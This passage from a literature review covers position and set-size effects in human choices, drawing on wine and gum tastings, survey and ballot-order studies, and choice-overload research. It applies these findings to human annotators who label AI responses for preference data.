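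With two wines, the published test statistic corresponds to 22 of 32 people (69%) choosing the first, though with so small a sample the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 82%. The first wine also beat the second and third in every longer sequence. In sets of four and five, the last wine also had an advantage, and the middle ones were chosen least. If position had no effect, results this uneven would occur less than 4% of the time for each set size.

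Mantonakis and colleagues explain the change with set size by assuming that people compare each new wine with their current favourite. If people prefer the new wine in 30% of these comparisons, they should choose the first of two wines 70% of the time. The first of three has to be preferred in two comparisons, so its chance is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. The last wine has to be preferred in only one, however long the sequence. The table shows the expected shares for each set size.

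| Wines in the set | Even split | First wine | Least-chosen middle wine | Last wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 70% | – | 30% |
| 3 | 33% | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| 4 | 25% | 34% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 20% | 24% | 10% | 30% |

The last wine's share stays at 30% as the set grows from two wines to five, while an even share falls from 50% to 20%. The same habit of comparison therefore puts the last wine at a disadvantage in a pair and at an advantage in a set of five, so a position correction estimated from pairs may not work for larger sets. The model also predicts that the last of three wines has an advantage over the second, which Mantonakis and colleagues did not observe. To fit their data closely, they had to assume that later favourites are harder to displace than earlier ones.

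Canic and Pachur (2014), in *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, turned this account into a formula and let the options differ in quality, which the identical wines could not. With probability π, the person keeps the current favorite without really considering the newcomer. Otherwise the newcomer wins in proportion to its quality, as under Luce's axiom:

P(newcomer wins) = (1 − π) × Q_new / (Q_new + Q_old)

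For equal options, π = 0.4 gives the 30% used above. Canic and Pachur simulated sequences of two to 20 options, with 100,000 runs for each combination of settings. When they removed the inertia, primacy disappeared, because an early option then has to win many fair contests. Differences in quality weakened recency and strengthened primacy. A late option usually competes against the best option so far, so it wins less often than it would against an average rival. AI responses differ in quality, so the model implies that the wine experiment overstates the advantage of coming last in a long set of them.

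### What expertise changes

Mantonakis and colleagues also divided their tasters by score on a wine questionnaire. Both halves favoured the first wine, but only the more knowledgeable half also favoured the last wine in sets of four or five. They propose that people who know wine keep looking for a better one and consider each new wine carefully, while others pay less attention as the tasting goes on. In sets of two and three, the knowledgeable tasters favoured the first wine more strongly than the others did, so expertise did not predict less bias.

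That evidence is thin, because each set size had only 13 to 21 knowledgeable tasters, and the researchers tested each half against an even split without testing whether the halves differed from each other. The wine samples were also identical, so the tasters' knowledge could not reveal a real difference between them. A programmer comparing two pieces of code, by contrast, can run them and may find a difference large enough that position no longer matters.

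*In the real world people prefer their last whisky when tasting options* (Quigley-McBride et al., 2018) checked the wine result outside the laboratory, using records of 136 real tastings of seven whiskies each. The last whisky got the highest ratings. This supports recency in long sequences but not the primacy that Mantonakis and colleagues found at every length. The whiskies were not served in random order, though, and a host may well save a good one for the end.

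### Good options, poor options and the order of comparison

Li and Epley (2009), in *When the best appears to be saved for last*, offer a reason why people favour the first option in some experiments and the last in others. Memories fade, and people tend to judge a poorly remembered option as closer to average. Suppose that an average option rates 5 and that the first option keeps only 80% of its distance from average by the time of choice. If both options deserve a 7, the person remembers the first as a 6.6 and picks the second. If both deserve a 3, the person remembers the first as a 3.4 and picks it. So people should favour the last option when the options are good (recency) and the first when they are poor (primacy). Li and Epley found this pattern in four experiments, with paintings, talent-show auditions, jellybeans and photographs of faces.

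Koh had reported much the same in 1967. People heard pairs of musical excerpts that others had rated as equally pleasant, and they tended to prefer the second of two pleasant excerpts and the first of two unpleasant ones. Psychophysicists describe such reversals with the *sensation-weighting model*, which gives each stimulus a weight according to how strongly it affects the comparison. For two equal stimuli of magnitude ψ, the first one's advantage is

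(s₁ − s₂) × (ψ − r)

where s₁ and s₂ are the weights and r is a reference level, roughly the average of what the person has experienced. With weights of 0.8 and 1 and a reference level of 5, the formula gives −0.4 for the two good options and +0.4 for the two poor ones, which are the same gaps as in the memory example. It is more general, because memory is only one of the things that can lower a weight. The analysis of brightness and size in *Time- and Space-Order Effects in Timed Discrimination of Brightness and Size* uses the same model.

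If preference labels behave this way, the usual correction can miss the bias because it fits a slot bonus with the same sign for every pair. In a dataset with equal numbers of good and poor pairs, the opposite biases would cancel and the fitted bonus would be close to zero, even though position had influenced nearly every close judgment. A developer who found no overall position effect would still have to check strong and weak responses separately. It is also not obvious which responses count as good. An annotator who sees only excellent answers may come to treat them as average, which would shift r and change the sign of the bias for pairs between its old and new values.

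The wording of the question can affect the weights too. In experiments with printed pairs of words, people who completed statements of the form "apple I like more than pear" tended to prefer the left of two attractive things and the right of two unattractive ones, such as headache and stomach ache. The pattern vanished when the answer options used arrows, which don't make either item the subject of the sentence. Asking whether Response A is better than Response B may therefore draw attention to A, wherever A is on the screen.

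Most of these experiments used pairs in which both items were good or both were poor, but annotators often see one strong response and one weak one. In *Dwelling on the bad*, Burns, Pothos and White (2026) found that a negative item changes people's judgment of a later positive item more than a positive item changes their judgment of a later negative one. A bad first response could therefore raise or lower annotators' judgment of a good second one, depending on whether they use the first as a contrast.

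### Choosing in a hurry

Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, argue that primacy comes from automatic judgment and that deliberation removes it. At a Boston train station, an experimenter put two similar pieces of bubble gum on a clipboard, one just after the other, and let each of 207 people keep the one they chose. The experimenter varied which brand came first and which side it was on. People who had to choose within about a second took the first piece 62% of the time, compared with 51% for people told to think before choosing.

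Their other two experiments relied mainly on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair a name or face with words such as "better" and "worse". In one, 123 participants saw pairs of salespeople and teams, viewing each option for 30 seconds. They were quicker to associate the first of a pair with "better", but showed no preference for it when asked directly. In the other, 31 participants saw photographs of two convicted criminals and associated the first more readily with deserving parole. This result is evidence against the idea that coming first merely makes a good thing seem better and a bad thing worse. It also fits poorly with the memory account, under which primacy should appear for the criminals but not for pleasant options like gum.

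The claim that deliberation removes the bias is weaker than it looks. The published test for the rushed group covers 113 people, which leaves 94 in the group that was not rushed. With groups of that size, the 11-percentage-point gap between the groups has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could explain it. There also appear to be no direct replications. An earlier manuscript by Carney and Banaji, *First is Best in Rapid Social Judgment and Consumer Decision*, described six experiments, while the published paper has three. In those three, people who gave direct answers, as annotators do, showed reliable primacy only when rushed.

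### Memory load and the chance to look back

If position effects depend on memory, a distraction should change them in different ways depending on when it occurs. People can mentally rehearse the first option while they wait for the next, and the last is still fresh when they choose. A distraction between options should therefore reduce the advantage of the first (primacy), and a distraction just before the choice should reduce the advantage of the last (recency). Bhui (2022) tested both predictions in *Order effects in choice are selectively modulated by cognitive load*, using sequences of five abstract images. Each image stayed on screen for five seconds, and participants named their favourite after all five had disappeared.

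In the first experiment, 69 students made 36 such choices each. On half the trials, they did a short letter puzzle after each image instead of waiting. In the first half of the session, the puzzles lowered the first image's share of choices from 25% to 21%. In the second experiment, with 113 participants, a ten-second puzzle before the choice lowered the last image's share from 25% to 21%. Both results were in the predicted direction, but Bhui describes the evidence for the first as suggestive, and the effect of the puzzles faded as the session went on. Primacy also fell in the second half of the session even without puzzles, perhaps because tired people rehearse less.

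This may explain why the earlier experiments disagree. Bhui points out that Mantonakis and colleagues had people wait between wines and found both primacy and recency, while Li and Epley filled the gaps with other tasks and found only recency. But memory can't be the whole explanation. In Bhui's experiments, the distractions did not change memory for the images in the same way they changed choices. Canic and Pachur also cite Bruine de Bruin's work on song contests, where later contestants did better whether judges scored each one immediately or waited until the end.

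Showing people all the items again before they choose can avoid much of the memory problem. *Order matters* (Hu, Domenech and Pessiglione, 2020) reports three experiments with 92 people in total. Participants rated foods, films, music albums and other items, then browsed sets of three to six of them one at a time before choosing a favourite. When people could not look back, the chance that they chose their highest-rated item fell by 1.5 percentage points for each step later it appeared in the sequence. When they could uncover items again with a click, they did so on only 12% of trials, and the drop was 2 points per step. When all the items reappeared together before the choice, the drop was 0.4 points per step, too small to distinguish from zero.

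Hu and colleagues think that people silently compare options as they go, and that each comparison makes the winner seem better and the loser worse. A good option that comes early accumulates more wins. This primacy effect favors the best option rather than whichever comes first, so it can improve accuracy when the best option is early and reduce it when the best option is late. The difference between experiments is less certain than the individual results. The drop was about 1.1 points per step larger when people could not look back than when everything was visible, but that difference is uncertain by about 0.8 points, based on the published standard errors.

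Showing all the options together doesn't generally remove position effects. *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays* (Bar-Hillel, 2015), a review of studies of shelves, menus and forms, found that the top and bottom positions have an advantage on restaurant menus, while the middle has an advantage on supermarket shelves and among multiple-choice answers. The first position does best on ballots, and in surveys it also matters whether respondents see or hear the list. *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice*, an APS summary of Bar-Hillel's work, adds that these patterns have many exceptions.

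Bar-Hillel attributes much of the preference for the middle to ease of reach, physical or mental. *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference* disputes this, because the preference depends on whether the items are pleasant, and ease of reach should help unpleasant items equally. It proposes instead that people assume the best things go in the middle. Kreplin, Thoma and Rodway, in *Looking behaviour and preference for artworks*, asked 50 people to choose among three paintings in a row. People favored the middle painting only when all three were identical and pleasant. When the paintings differed, they no longer favored the middle one, even though they still looked more at some positions than at others.

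### From sips and pictures to long texts

Experiments with identical options can detect a position effect well, but they are poor for estimating how much it matters in practice. If the split of 22 to 10 between two identical wines came from a slot bonus, the bonus would be 0.79. Moving an option from second to first would then raise its share by nearly 38 percentage points if the options were equal, but would raise the better response's share by only 3 points if the two responses' scores differed by 4. The laboratory figures are therefore closer to a worst case, though annotators comparing two nearly identical responses could approach it.

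The wine and gum experiments also collected one choice per person. If half the participants leaned toward the first option and half toward the last, the average would look unbiased. An annotator gives hundreds or thousands of labels, so a personal habit would recur throughout them. Bhui and Hu and colleagues collected many choices from each person, but they mostly analysed group averages, and their participants judged pictures that take seconds to view.

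Reading responses is slower, and it is partly sequential and partly simultaneous. An average response in HelpSteer3-Preference takes more than a minute to read. Both responses stay on the screen, as in the condition where Hu and colleagues found no clear effect. But rereading takes effort, as did uncovering an item in the condition where people seldom did so and the effect remained. Unlike a second gum or wine, a second response can also change what the reader knows about the first. For example, an annotator who accepts a plausible claim in Response A may learn from Response B that it is false.

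The experiments give conflicting predictions for the most common labelling task, a choice between two good responses. The two-wine result predicts that annotators will prefer the first response, while Li and Epley's account predicts that they will prefer the second. The gum experiment predicts a preference for the first if the annotator is rushing, and perhaps no preference otherwise.

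## Survey and ballot experiments on the order of options

As in the laboratory, the first option gained in some survey studies and the last in others. Whether people read or hear the options explains much of this difference. People tend to favour the first options in a list they read and the last options in a list they hear. The leading explanation is satisficing, or giving an answer that is merely good enough. Elections offer a larger test, because some American states rotate candidates' names from district to district or draw their order by lottery.

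### Satisficing theory

The psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing to survey research, most fully in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). In this theory, a respondent who answers carefully interprets the question, searches memory for relevant information, combines what comes to mind into a judgment, and matches that judgment to one of the options.

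A person who finds this too much work can reduce the effort in two ways. In *weak satisficing*, the person takes all four steps, but carelessly, and settles for the first acceptable answer. In *strong satisficing*, the person skips the memory search and the judgment and gives any answer that looks reasonable, such as "no opinion". An annotator who reads the first response and skims the second would be a weak satisficer, and one who clicks without reading would be a strong one.

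How often people satisfice depends on the difficulty of the task, their ability, and their motivation to answer well. Difficulty should increase satisficing most among less able respondents.

The predictions about order also assume that people look for reasons to choose an option more readily than reasons to reject it. Someone reading a list comes to the first option fresh and usually finds something in its favour. By the later options, the reader is tired and still thinking about the earlier ones, so he or she gives the later ones less thought and finds fewer reasons to choose them, which produces primacy. If each of five options has a 40% chance of seeming acceptable, a reader who takes the first acceptable one picks the first option 40% of the time and the fifth only 5% of the time. If a quarter of readers do this and the rest compare all five fairly, the first option's share rises from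 20% to about 25%.

When a list is read aloud, each option interrupts thought about the one before it. Respondents get a pause to think only after the last option, which is also the freshest in memory, so the same habits then favor it (a recency effect).

### A card with 13 qualities

Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, looked for these shortcuts in the 1980 General Social Survey, a long-running interview survey of American adults, and analysed an order experiment in the 1984 survey. Interviewers handed people a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked which three were the most desirable. About 900 people saw the standard order and about 450 saw it reversed.

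The share of people who put "has good manners" in their top three fell from 26% when it was listed first on the card to 10% when it was listed last. Honesty fell from 66% when listed third to 48% when listed eleventh, and "is considerate of others" rose from 25% when listed eleventh to 40% when listed third. Honesty ranked first and good judgment second in both versions, but good manners dropped from fifth in the ranking to eleventh.

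The effect was stronger among people with no college education and low scores on a ten-word vocabulary test. In that group, all six of the qualities at the ends of the list showed a reliable order effect, but only one of the six did among people with some college and high scores. People who saw the standard order had more education than those who saw the other order, though Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

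People also named the three *least* important qualities, and the order made almost no difference to those answers. By then they had been through the list once and had three fewer items to consider, so familiarity may have protected them from the bias. The main dimension behind the answers, which ran from valuing obedience to valuing independence, was the same in both versions, and each quality reflected it to the same degree wherever it appeared in the list. Answers about early items also contained extra variation unrelated to the person's values. Order can therefore badly distort how popular each option looks without changing the broad pattern of how the options relate to one another.

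### Two options over the telephone

A long list on a card is close to the worst case for bias from the order of options. In the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran a series of split-ballot experiments, which give random parts of a sample different versions of a question. Many of the experiments on order from that era found no effect, but single surveys of this kind are too small to detect a shift of two or three points reliably.

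*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) pooled 548 experiments from 149 Gallup telephone surveys. Every question had two options, and a random half of the respondents heard them in reverse order. On average, an option's share of responses was 2.19 percentage points higher when it came last. The advantage of coming last (recency) was statistically reliable in 19% of the experiments, and the advantage of coming first (primacy) in fewer than 2%, so a designer who looked at only one question would most likely have concluded that order didn't matter.

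The size of the effect varied much as the theory predicts. It averaged 2.9 points among people who had not finished high school, 2.6 among high school graduates with no college, and 0.6 among those with at least some college. It was larger when the options were full sentences instead of single words, and when the questions had long words and sentences. Long words and sentences in the question made a large difference among the least educated and almost none among people who had been to college, and the theory predicts this interaction between difficulty and ability. Recency also grew with the number of questions already asked.

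Wording also affected recency. When a question begins "Which of the following", people know to wait for the whole list. A question such as "How do you feel about President Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" sounds complete after its first sentence, so some people start to form an answer before they hear any options. Recency was about 1.5 points weaker in questions of the second kind. Some people may have formed an opinion early and then accepted the first option that matched it, which would cancel out the recency among other respondents. The weaker effect therefore need not mean that people answered these questions more carefully, as Holbrook and colleagues point out.

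Reversing a rating scale, so that it runs from "disagree" to "agree" or the reverse, usually has a smaller effect. *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* reviews ten such studies. In nine of them, the average answer shifted by between 0.04 and 0.18 standard deviations, and in the other it shifted by 0.66. Annotation scales also have a direction, for instance from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", which a designer can reverse without swapping the responses.

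### Where readers look

If satisficing causes primacy, people should read the top of a list more closely than the bottom. Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2010), in *Eye-Tracking Data*, tested this by recording eye movements during a web survey. People spent longer on the first few options and tended to choose them, whatever they were. They seldom looked at definitions that were one click away, and they paid little attention to options that the page hid at first. Some people took far more of these shortcuts than others.

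People also skip more when there is more text to read. *Lost in the crowd* tracked the eyes of 32 people as they chose between a conventional and a complementary treatment. In one version of the task, all 32 looked at every feature at least once when each treatment was described by three features, but 17 did when there were eight. Each feature was a few words in a table, far less text than a paragraph of an AI response.

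Position seems to have a weaker effect when two options appear side by side. Selivanova and Krabbe (2018), in *Eye tracking to explore attendance in health-state descriptions*, found that people looked slightly longer at the left-hand description, but they tested only ten people, on seven choices each.

### Ballots as natural experiments

People face no penalty for a wrong survey answer, but their votes have consequences. Where officials vary the order of names on the ballot, researchers can measure how much a candidate's position affects their share of the vote.

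Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, studied the 1992 elections in Ohio's three largest counties. The name order rotated from one precinct to the next, with the top name moving to the bottom, so every candidate came first in some precincts. Precincts with different orders were similar in turnout and, in the one county where they could check, in income, education and race. Order had a reliable effect in 57 of the 118 contests. It nearly always helped the candidate listed first, who gained an average of 2.5 percentage points compared with being listed last. The advantage was larger when the ballot showed no party names, newspapers had hardly covered the contest, or no incumbent was running.

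California's ballot lottery led one analysis to overestimate the benefit of being listed first. Since 1975, state officials have drawn the letters of the alphabet from a lottery drum to set the order of names in the first of 80 districts, then moved the top name to the bottom in each district after that. An analysis of the 2000 presidential election found that George W. Bush did more than nine points better in districts where his name was first than in those where it was last. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) showed that the lottery, held only once per election, happened to put Bush first in districts with more registered Republicans. Their share of registered voters before the election followed nearly the same pattern across ballot positions as Bush's vote did. By the same method, Al Gore appeared to lose four and a half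 points by being listed first.

Center for Civic Design (2025), a guide for election officials, still repeats the error by giving ten points for Bush as the largest known effect. MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects*, an overview of the research, does the same. An annotation project can make the same mistake if its software draws a random order once per batch instead of once per task. Any other difference between batches, such as the annotators or the difficulty of the prompts, then looks like an effect of position.

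Ho and Imai got a steadier estimate by combining 80 contests from 21 elections held between 1978 and 2002, each election with its own lottery draw. In general elections, being listed first made no detectable difference for Democrats or Republicans. In primaries, where voters can't use party to choose because all the candidates belong to the same one, being listed first gained both parties' candidates about two percentage points.

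Other primaries show the same effect. Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, report that candidates in New York City's 1998 Democratic primary did best when listed first in 71 of 79 contests. In seven of those 71, the advantage of being listed first was larger than the winner's margin. Democracy Docket's *How Ballot Design Impacts Election Results* describes a study of Texas primaries that found an effect of one or two points in prominent contests and up to ten points in others. The table lists both well-known and obscure contests. The Ohio figures compare first place with last, while the California figures compare first place with all other positions.

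| Contest | Points gained by coming first |
|---|---|
| US president, Ohio 1992 (Bush and Clinton) | −0.4 to 0.5 |
| California general elections, Democrats and Republicans | about 0 |
| Texas primaries, prominent contests | 1 to 2 |
| California primaries, Democrats and Republicans | 1.9 to 2.2 |
| California schools superintendent, general elections, no party names | 2.0 |
| Ohio Supreme Court seats, 1992, no party names | 0.4 to 6.3 |
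| Texas primaries, least prominent contests | up to 10 |

People who already have an opinion are hard to sway by reordering the options, but those without one rely on whatever cues the page provides. The effect varied too much across the Ohio court seats to be summarized by a single number, though. The same candidates for chief justice gained between two and six points from ballot order in the county around Columbus, and between half a point and two points in the county around Cincinnati.

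### Longer ballots

Elections for city councils and school boards provide rare evidence on set size outside the laboratory. Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, collected data on 7,846 of these contests held in California from 1995 to 2008. A lottery set one order for all voters in each contest, so the researchers counted who won instead of comparing vote shares. Candidates listed first won 55.1% of the time, against the 50.3% expected if order had no effect. By this estimate, about one in ten candidates who would otherwise lose win because they are listed first. The table shows win rates for single-seat contests, calculated from the counts that Meredith and Salant published.

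| Candidates | Contests | Even chance | First on the ballot wins | Last on the ballot wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,717 | 50% | 53% | 47% |
| 3 | 609 | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| 4 | 219 | 25% | 31% | 24% |
| 5 | 83 | 20% | 29% | 19% |

The first candidate's advantage grows from three points with two candidates to nine with five. The five-candidate figure comes from so few contests that chance could shift it by about nine points either way, but Meredith and Salant also found a larger advantage in longer lists when they analysed all the contests together. Part of the growth may be arithmetic, since the same small bonus may decide more contests when votes are spread over more candidates. The last candidate never does better than chance here, whereas the last wine had a clear advantage in sets of four and five. This may be because voters can still see the whole list when they choose, while tasters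 have already drunk the wines.

*Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) confirms, using data from more than 29,000 Californian local elections up to 2021, that candidates get more votes when they are randomly listed first. The study examined whether women and ethnic minorities benefit more or less than other candidates from being first.

*Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* covers mayoral and congressional elections in 2022 that asked voters to rank the candidates. Single positions on the ballot had little effect, but some voters seemed to take a shortcut and rank by pattern, for example by numbering the names straight down the page. Randomizing the order spreads the benefit evenly among the candidates but does not supply the missing opinions. The problem is worse in preference data, because an annotator who numbers nine responses from top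 to bottom adds 36 arbitrary pairs to the training data. These pairs never contradict one another, so checking the ranking for consistency would not catch them.

### Rival explanations

*Limited memory* is the obvious alternative explanation for recency in lists that people hear, because the last option is easiest to recall. It can't explain primacy on cards and ballots, where nobody has to remember the options. The evidence is mixed even for telephone surveys. Working memory declines sharply after about 65, so older people should show more recency, and the psychologist Bärbel Knäuper found that they did in Schuman and Presser's data from the 1970s. In the Gallup experiments, Holbrook and colleagues found no difference, with recency effects of 2.1 points for people aged 65 and over and 2.2 for everyone else. They suspect that schooling partly explains the earlier result, since older Americans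 in the 1970s had much less of it than younger ones. But difficult questions increased recency more among older people, so memory may contribute when there is a lot to remember.

*A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann, 1992) offers another account, in which the direction of the order effect depends on how plausible the options are. In this model, extra thought helps a plausible option and hurts an implausible one. Readers think most about the first option, so an implausible first option should suffer. Miller and Krosnick accept this reasoning and predict recency effects when voters can think only of reasons against every candidate. Ohio's elections showed little sign of this, with just two reliable recency effects among the two-candidate contests, though few of those candidates were well enough known to be disliked. In Li and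 Epley's laboratory experiments, by contrast, people favoured the first of several poor options. Nobody seems to have established which pattern would hold for two bad essays that stay on the screen.

People might also *anchor* on the first option, using it as the standard for judging the rest. Krosnick and Alwin gave this as one of their reasons to expect primacy on cards. But people could also anchor on the first option they hear over the telephone, and there the last option has the advantage. Anchoring and satisficing are harder to tell apart for written lists. People spend more time looking at early options, which fits satisficing, but they may also look longer at an option they are using as a standard. The better evidence for satisficing is that the effects weaken with education and grow with difficulty, which anchoring alone does not predict.

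Finally, order can carry information. Belloni, Fang and Pekeč (2025) studied judicial elections in North Carolina, where some contests on a ballot show party names and others don't. Partisan voters may assume that the parties are listed in the same order in every contest, and vote for the wrong candidate when the order changes. These voters are paying attention and making a sensible inference from a misleading layout. Daeubler and Rudolph (2018) likewise distinguish voters who stop at the first good-enough name from voters who treat a high place on a party's list as a sign of merit.

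Meredith and Salant tested satisficing directly, using contests in which voters fill two or three seats. A satisficing voter reads down the ballot and votes for each acceptable name until the votes run out. With two votes, the voter always gets as far as the second name, so the candidates listed first and second should do equally well. Instead, candidates listed second were about seven percentage points less likely to win than those listed first. In two-seat contests, there should also be an extra drop after the second name, because the voter might run out of votes before reaching the third, but Meredith and Salant found no such drop.

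Assuming voters knew they had more than one vote, this rules out a simple stopping rule as the full explanation. It doesn't rule out Krosnick's broader version, in which people keep reading but think less about each successive name. Requiring annotators to scroll to the end of every response would help if they stopped reading once they found a good one, but would change little if they read everything with declining care.

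### From voters to annotators

We can use the theory's three conditions to infer how option order might affect people who label AI responses, based on how it affects survey respondents and voters, but this inference is no substitute for an experiment on annotators.

Screening and education should help with ability. Order moved the answers of college-educated respondents by only 0.6 points, and many annotation projects now hire specialists. But an interviewer could read even Gallup's hardest question over the telephone. It is unknown whether education protects people equally well when each option runs to 1,700 characters, and the falling attention in *Lost in the crowd* is a reason for caution.

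Annotators could be more or less motivated than voters to choose carefully. They are paid, and a project can check their work and drop the careless ones, whereas nobody checks a voter's choices. But pay per label rewards speed, and an annotator on a project that doesn't allow ties or skips has to choose something, while a voter who knows nothing about the candidates for county recorder can leave that contest blank, as many do.

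The biggest difference between voting and annotation is the task itself. Annotators normally don't know which model wrote which response, so they have nothing like a party name, and in that respect their task resembles a judicial election more than a presidential one. But they have both responses in front of them, and someone who reads them properly knows far more about them than most voters know about a judge. Obscure contests are therefore a better guide to annotators who skim than to annotators who read. The difference between reading and hearing the options should also carry over, which implies that people who compare two spoken AI responses will lean toward the second.

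A five-point gap between first and second place in an even two-way contest is a slot bonus of 0.10, compared with 0.79 for the two identical wines. Randomizing the order would make a bonus that small harmless. But the same average could also arise if one voter in 20 always picked the top name and the rest ignored order. An annotator with that habit would be a much bigger problem than the average suggests.

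Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this literature to AI in *Position*. They argue that many preference labels record no real preference, especially on questions of value, and that labels are safer to rely on when one response is clearly better. In two datasets of human ratings, they found that people were often inconsistent. Dropping the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. That result doesn't isolate the effect of order, but Ghafouri and colleagues recommend randomizing presentation order as a test for satisficing.

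## Marketing experiments on the size and make-up of the set

Californian candidates gained more from being listed first on a long ballot than on a short one, but the number of candidates in each contest was not randomly assigned. Marketing researchers can add and remove options as they like. Their most famous finding is that too many options put buyers off, but for preference labels it matters more whether larger sets make people's choices less consistent and whether an extra option can change which of two others they prefer.

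### Choice overload

In 2000 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either six or 24 exotic jams. The larger display drew more shoppers, but only 3% of those who saw it bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. In another experiment, people picked a chocolate from six or from 30. Those choosing from 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder, and they rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those choosing from six. When the experimenters offered a box of chocolates or money as payment, 48% of the small-set group took the chocolates, compared with 12% of the large-set group.

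In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) pooled 50 experiments, many of them unpublished, to test how general choice overload is. The experiments had 5,036 participants in total. The small sets averaged seven options and the large ones 34. Overall, the larger set made people worse off by 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.09 to 0.12), which is practically no effect. Direct replications had also failed. Scheibehenne repeated the jam study with 504 people in a German supermarket and found no sign of overload.

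Real effects in opposite directions can average to zero, and the results did vary more than chance would explain. But much of the variation came from a few extreme experiments. When Scheibehenne and his co-authors dropped the six highest and six lowest results, the share of variation that chance could not explain fell from 68% to 22%. People who knew the products well or already knew what they wanted did better with more options. Published experiments showed about a quarter of a standard deviation more overload than unpublished ones, so journals had probably favoured the surprising result. The size of the larger set made no detectable difference, whether the researchers fitted a straight line or a curve.

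Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice overload*, came to a different conclusion from 99 observations of 7,202 people. They found that overload is more likely when the task is difficult, the set of options is complex, preferences are uncertain, or people want to choose with as little effort as possible. After accounting for these conditions, they found a statistically significant overall effect of set size.

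The two analyses conflict less than they appear to. Scheibehenne and colleagues averaged over whatever conditions experimenters had happened to choose. If half the experiments use people with firm preferences, who benefit from variety, and half use people without them, who are worse off with it, the average effect is near zero even though the effect in each group is not. The researchers could test a condition statistically only if enough experiments had recorded it, so they discussed the other conditions one at a time. In one experiment they discussed, more options reduced satisfaction only when people had to hurry. In another, going from six pencils to 30 lowered satisfaction by 0.8 standard deviations when the experimenters described six attributes of each pencil, but not when they described only one.

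Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, add an explanation based on the fact that nearly all of these experiments compare one small set with one large set. Suppose that satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a peak and then falls at the same rate. An experiment that compares six options with 24 will find overload if the peak is at 10 and the opposite if it is at 20, because the result reverses when the peak passes the midpoint of 15. The two results contradict each other and average close to zero, even though a large enough set would reduce satisfaction in both cases. Zhang and Xu argue that familiarity with the products moves the peak toward larger sets and that time pressure moves it toward smaller ones. Their simulations suggest that a shifting peak is the only likely source of the pattern in the published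 results. If they are right, overload is real, but the number of options at which it begins varies.

I think that's about as far as this literature can go.

Choice overload experiments are of limited use for studying preference labels because they count how many people walk away without choosing, or ask people how they feel afterwards. Chernev and colleagues found that satisfaction or confidence, regret, putting off the choice, and willingness to switch work equally well as measures of overload. None of these measures shows whether people picked the option they would have preferred after careful study. Annotators who have to answer can't walk away. They may also regret a correct choice, or happily settle for the first decent response and miss a better one.

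Choice overload could still affect the labels where annotators can skip a set or declare a tie. If they skip long or closely matched sets more often, the data will lack those comparisons and make annotators look more decisive than they are.

### How noise changes with the number of options

Economists who study transport and the environment have measured something closer to label quality. In a *stated-choice experiment*, people choose among hypothetical options laid out in a table, such as three routes to work with different times and tolls. From many such choices, the researchers estimate how much weight people give each attribute and how random their choices are.

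The chance of picking the best option falls as a set grows, even if people read just as carefully, so a lower chance is not in itself evidence of more noise. Suppose the best option's score is 1 point above every rival's. Under Luce's axiom, people choose it 73% of the time from two options, 58% from three and 48% from four, but the odds of choosing it over any one rival stay at 2.7 to 1. Extra noise shrinks those odds. If adding a fourth option made people careless enough to shrink every score gap by 30%, the odds would drop to 2 to 1.

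In 2005 Caussade and colleagues reported an experiment in Chile that varied the design of the choice task. Different people saw three, four or five alternatives, with three to six attributes each. More attributes clearly made choices noisier. The number of alternatives had the next largest effect, with less noise at four than at three or five. The design did not systematically change how much people would pay to save time, so it affected the consistency of their choices more than their apparent preferences.

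DeShazo and Fermo found a similar curve in 2002, with noise falling at first as alternatives were added and then rising. A larger set is more likely to contain something that suits the person, who may then choose with more conviction. Eventually, the work of comparing alternatives outweighs this benefit. But the evidence for the exact set size at which noise is lowest is weak, because the Chilean experiment used only three sizes and its turning point depends on the middle one.

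Swait and Adamowicz argued in 2001 that counting options is too crude, because a large set can be easy. They measured complexity by *entropy*, which depends on how evenly the options are matched:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the predicted chance of choosing option i. Two equally good options have an entropy of 0.69, and four equally good ones 1.39. Four options of which one should win 91% of the time and the others 3% each have an entropy of only 0.40, so by this measure they are easier than an even pair. Swait and Adamowicz found that noise did depend on entropy. For AI developers, this means that an average error rate for sets of four would conceal large differences between sets with an obvious winner and sets without one.

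A larger set may provide enough extra information to justify some extra noise. Under the Plackett-Luce model, when responses are nearly equal in quality, a single pick from m responses carries information in proportion to 1 − 1/m. A ranking is a series of picks from K responses, then K − 1, and so on down to two. Reading and comparing two responses therefore yields 0.5 units of information, while reading and ranking four yields 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2, or 1.92 units. Information is inversely proportional to the square of the noise, which gives the break-even points in the last column.

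| Task | Information per response read (pair = 1) | Extra noise that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from 2 | 1.00 | – |
| Pick the best of 3 | 0.89 | no gain to cancel |
| Pick the best of 4 | 0.75 | no gain to cancel |
| Rank 3 | 1.56 | 25% |
| Rank 4 | 1.92 | 38% |
| Rank 9 | 2.74 | 66% |

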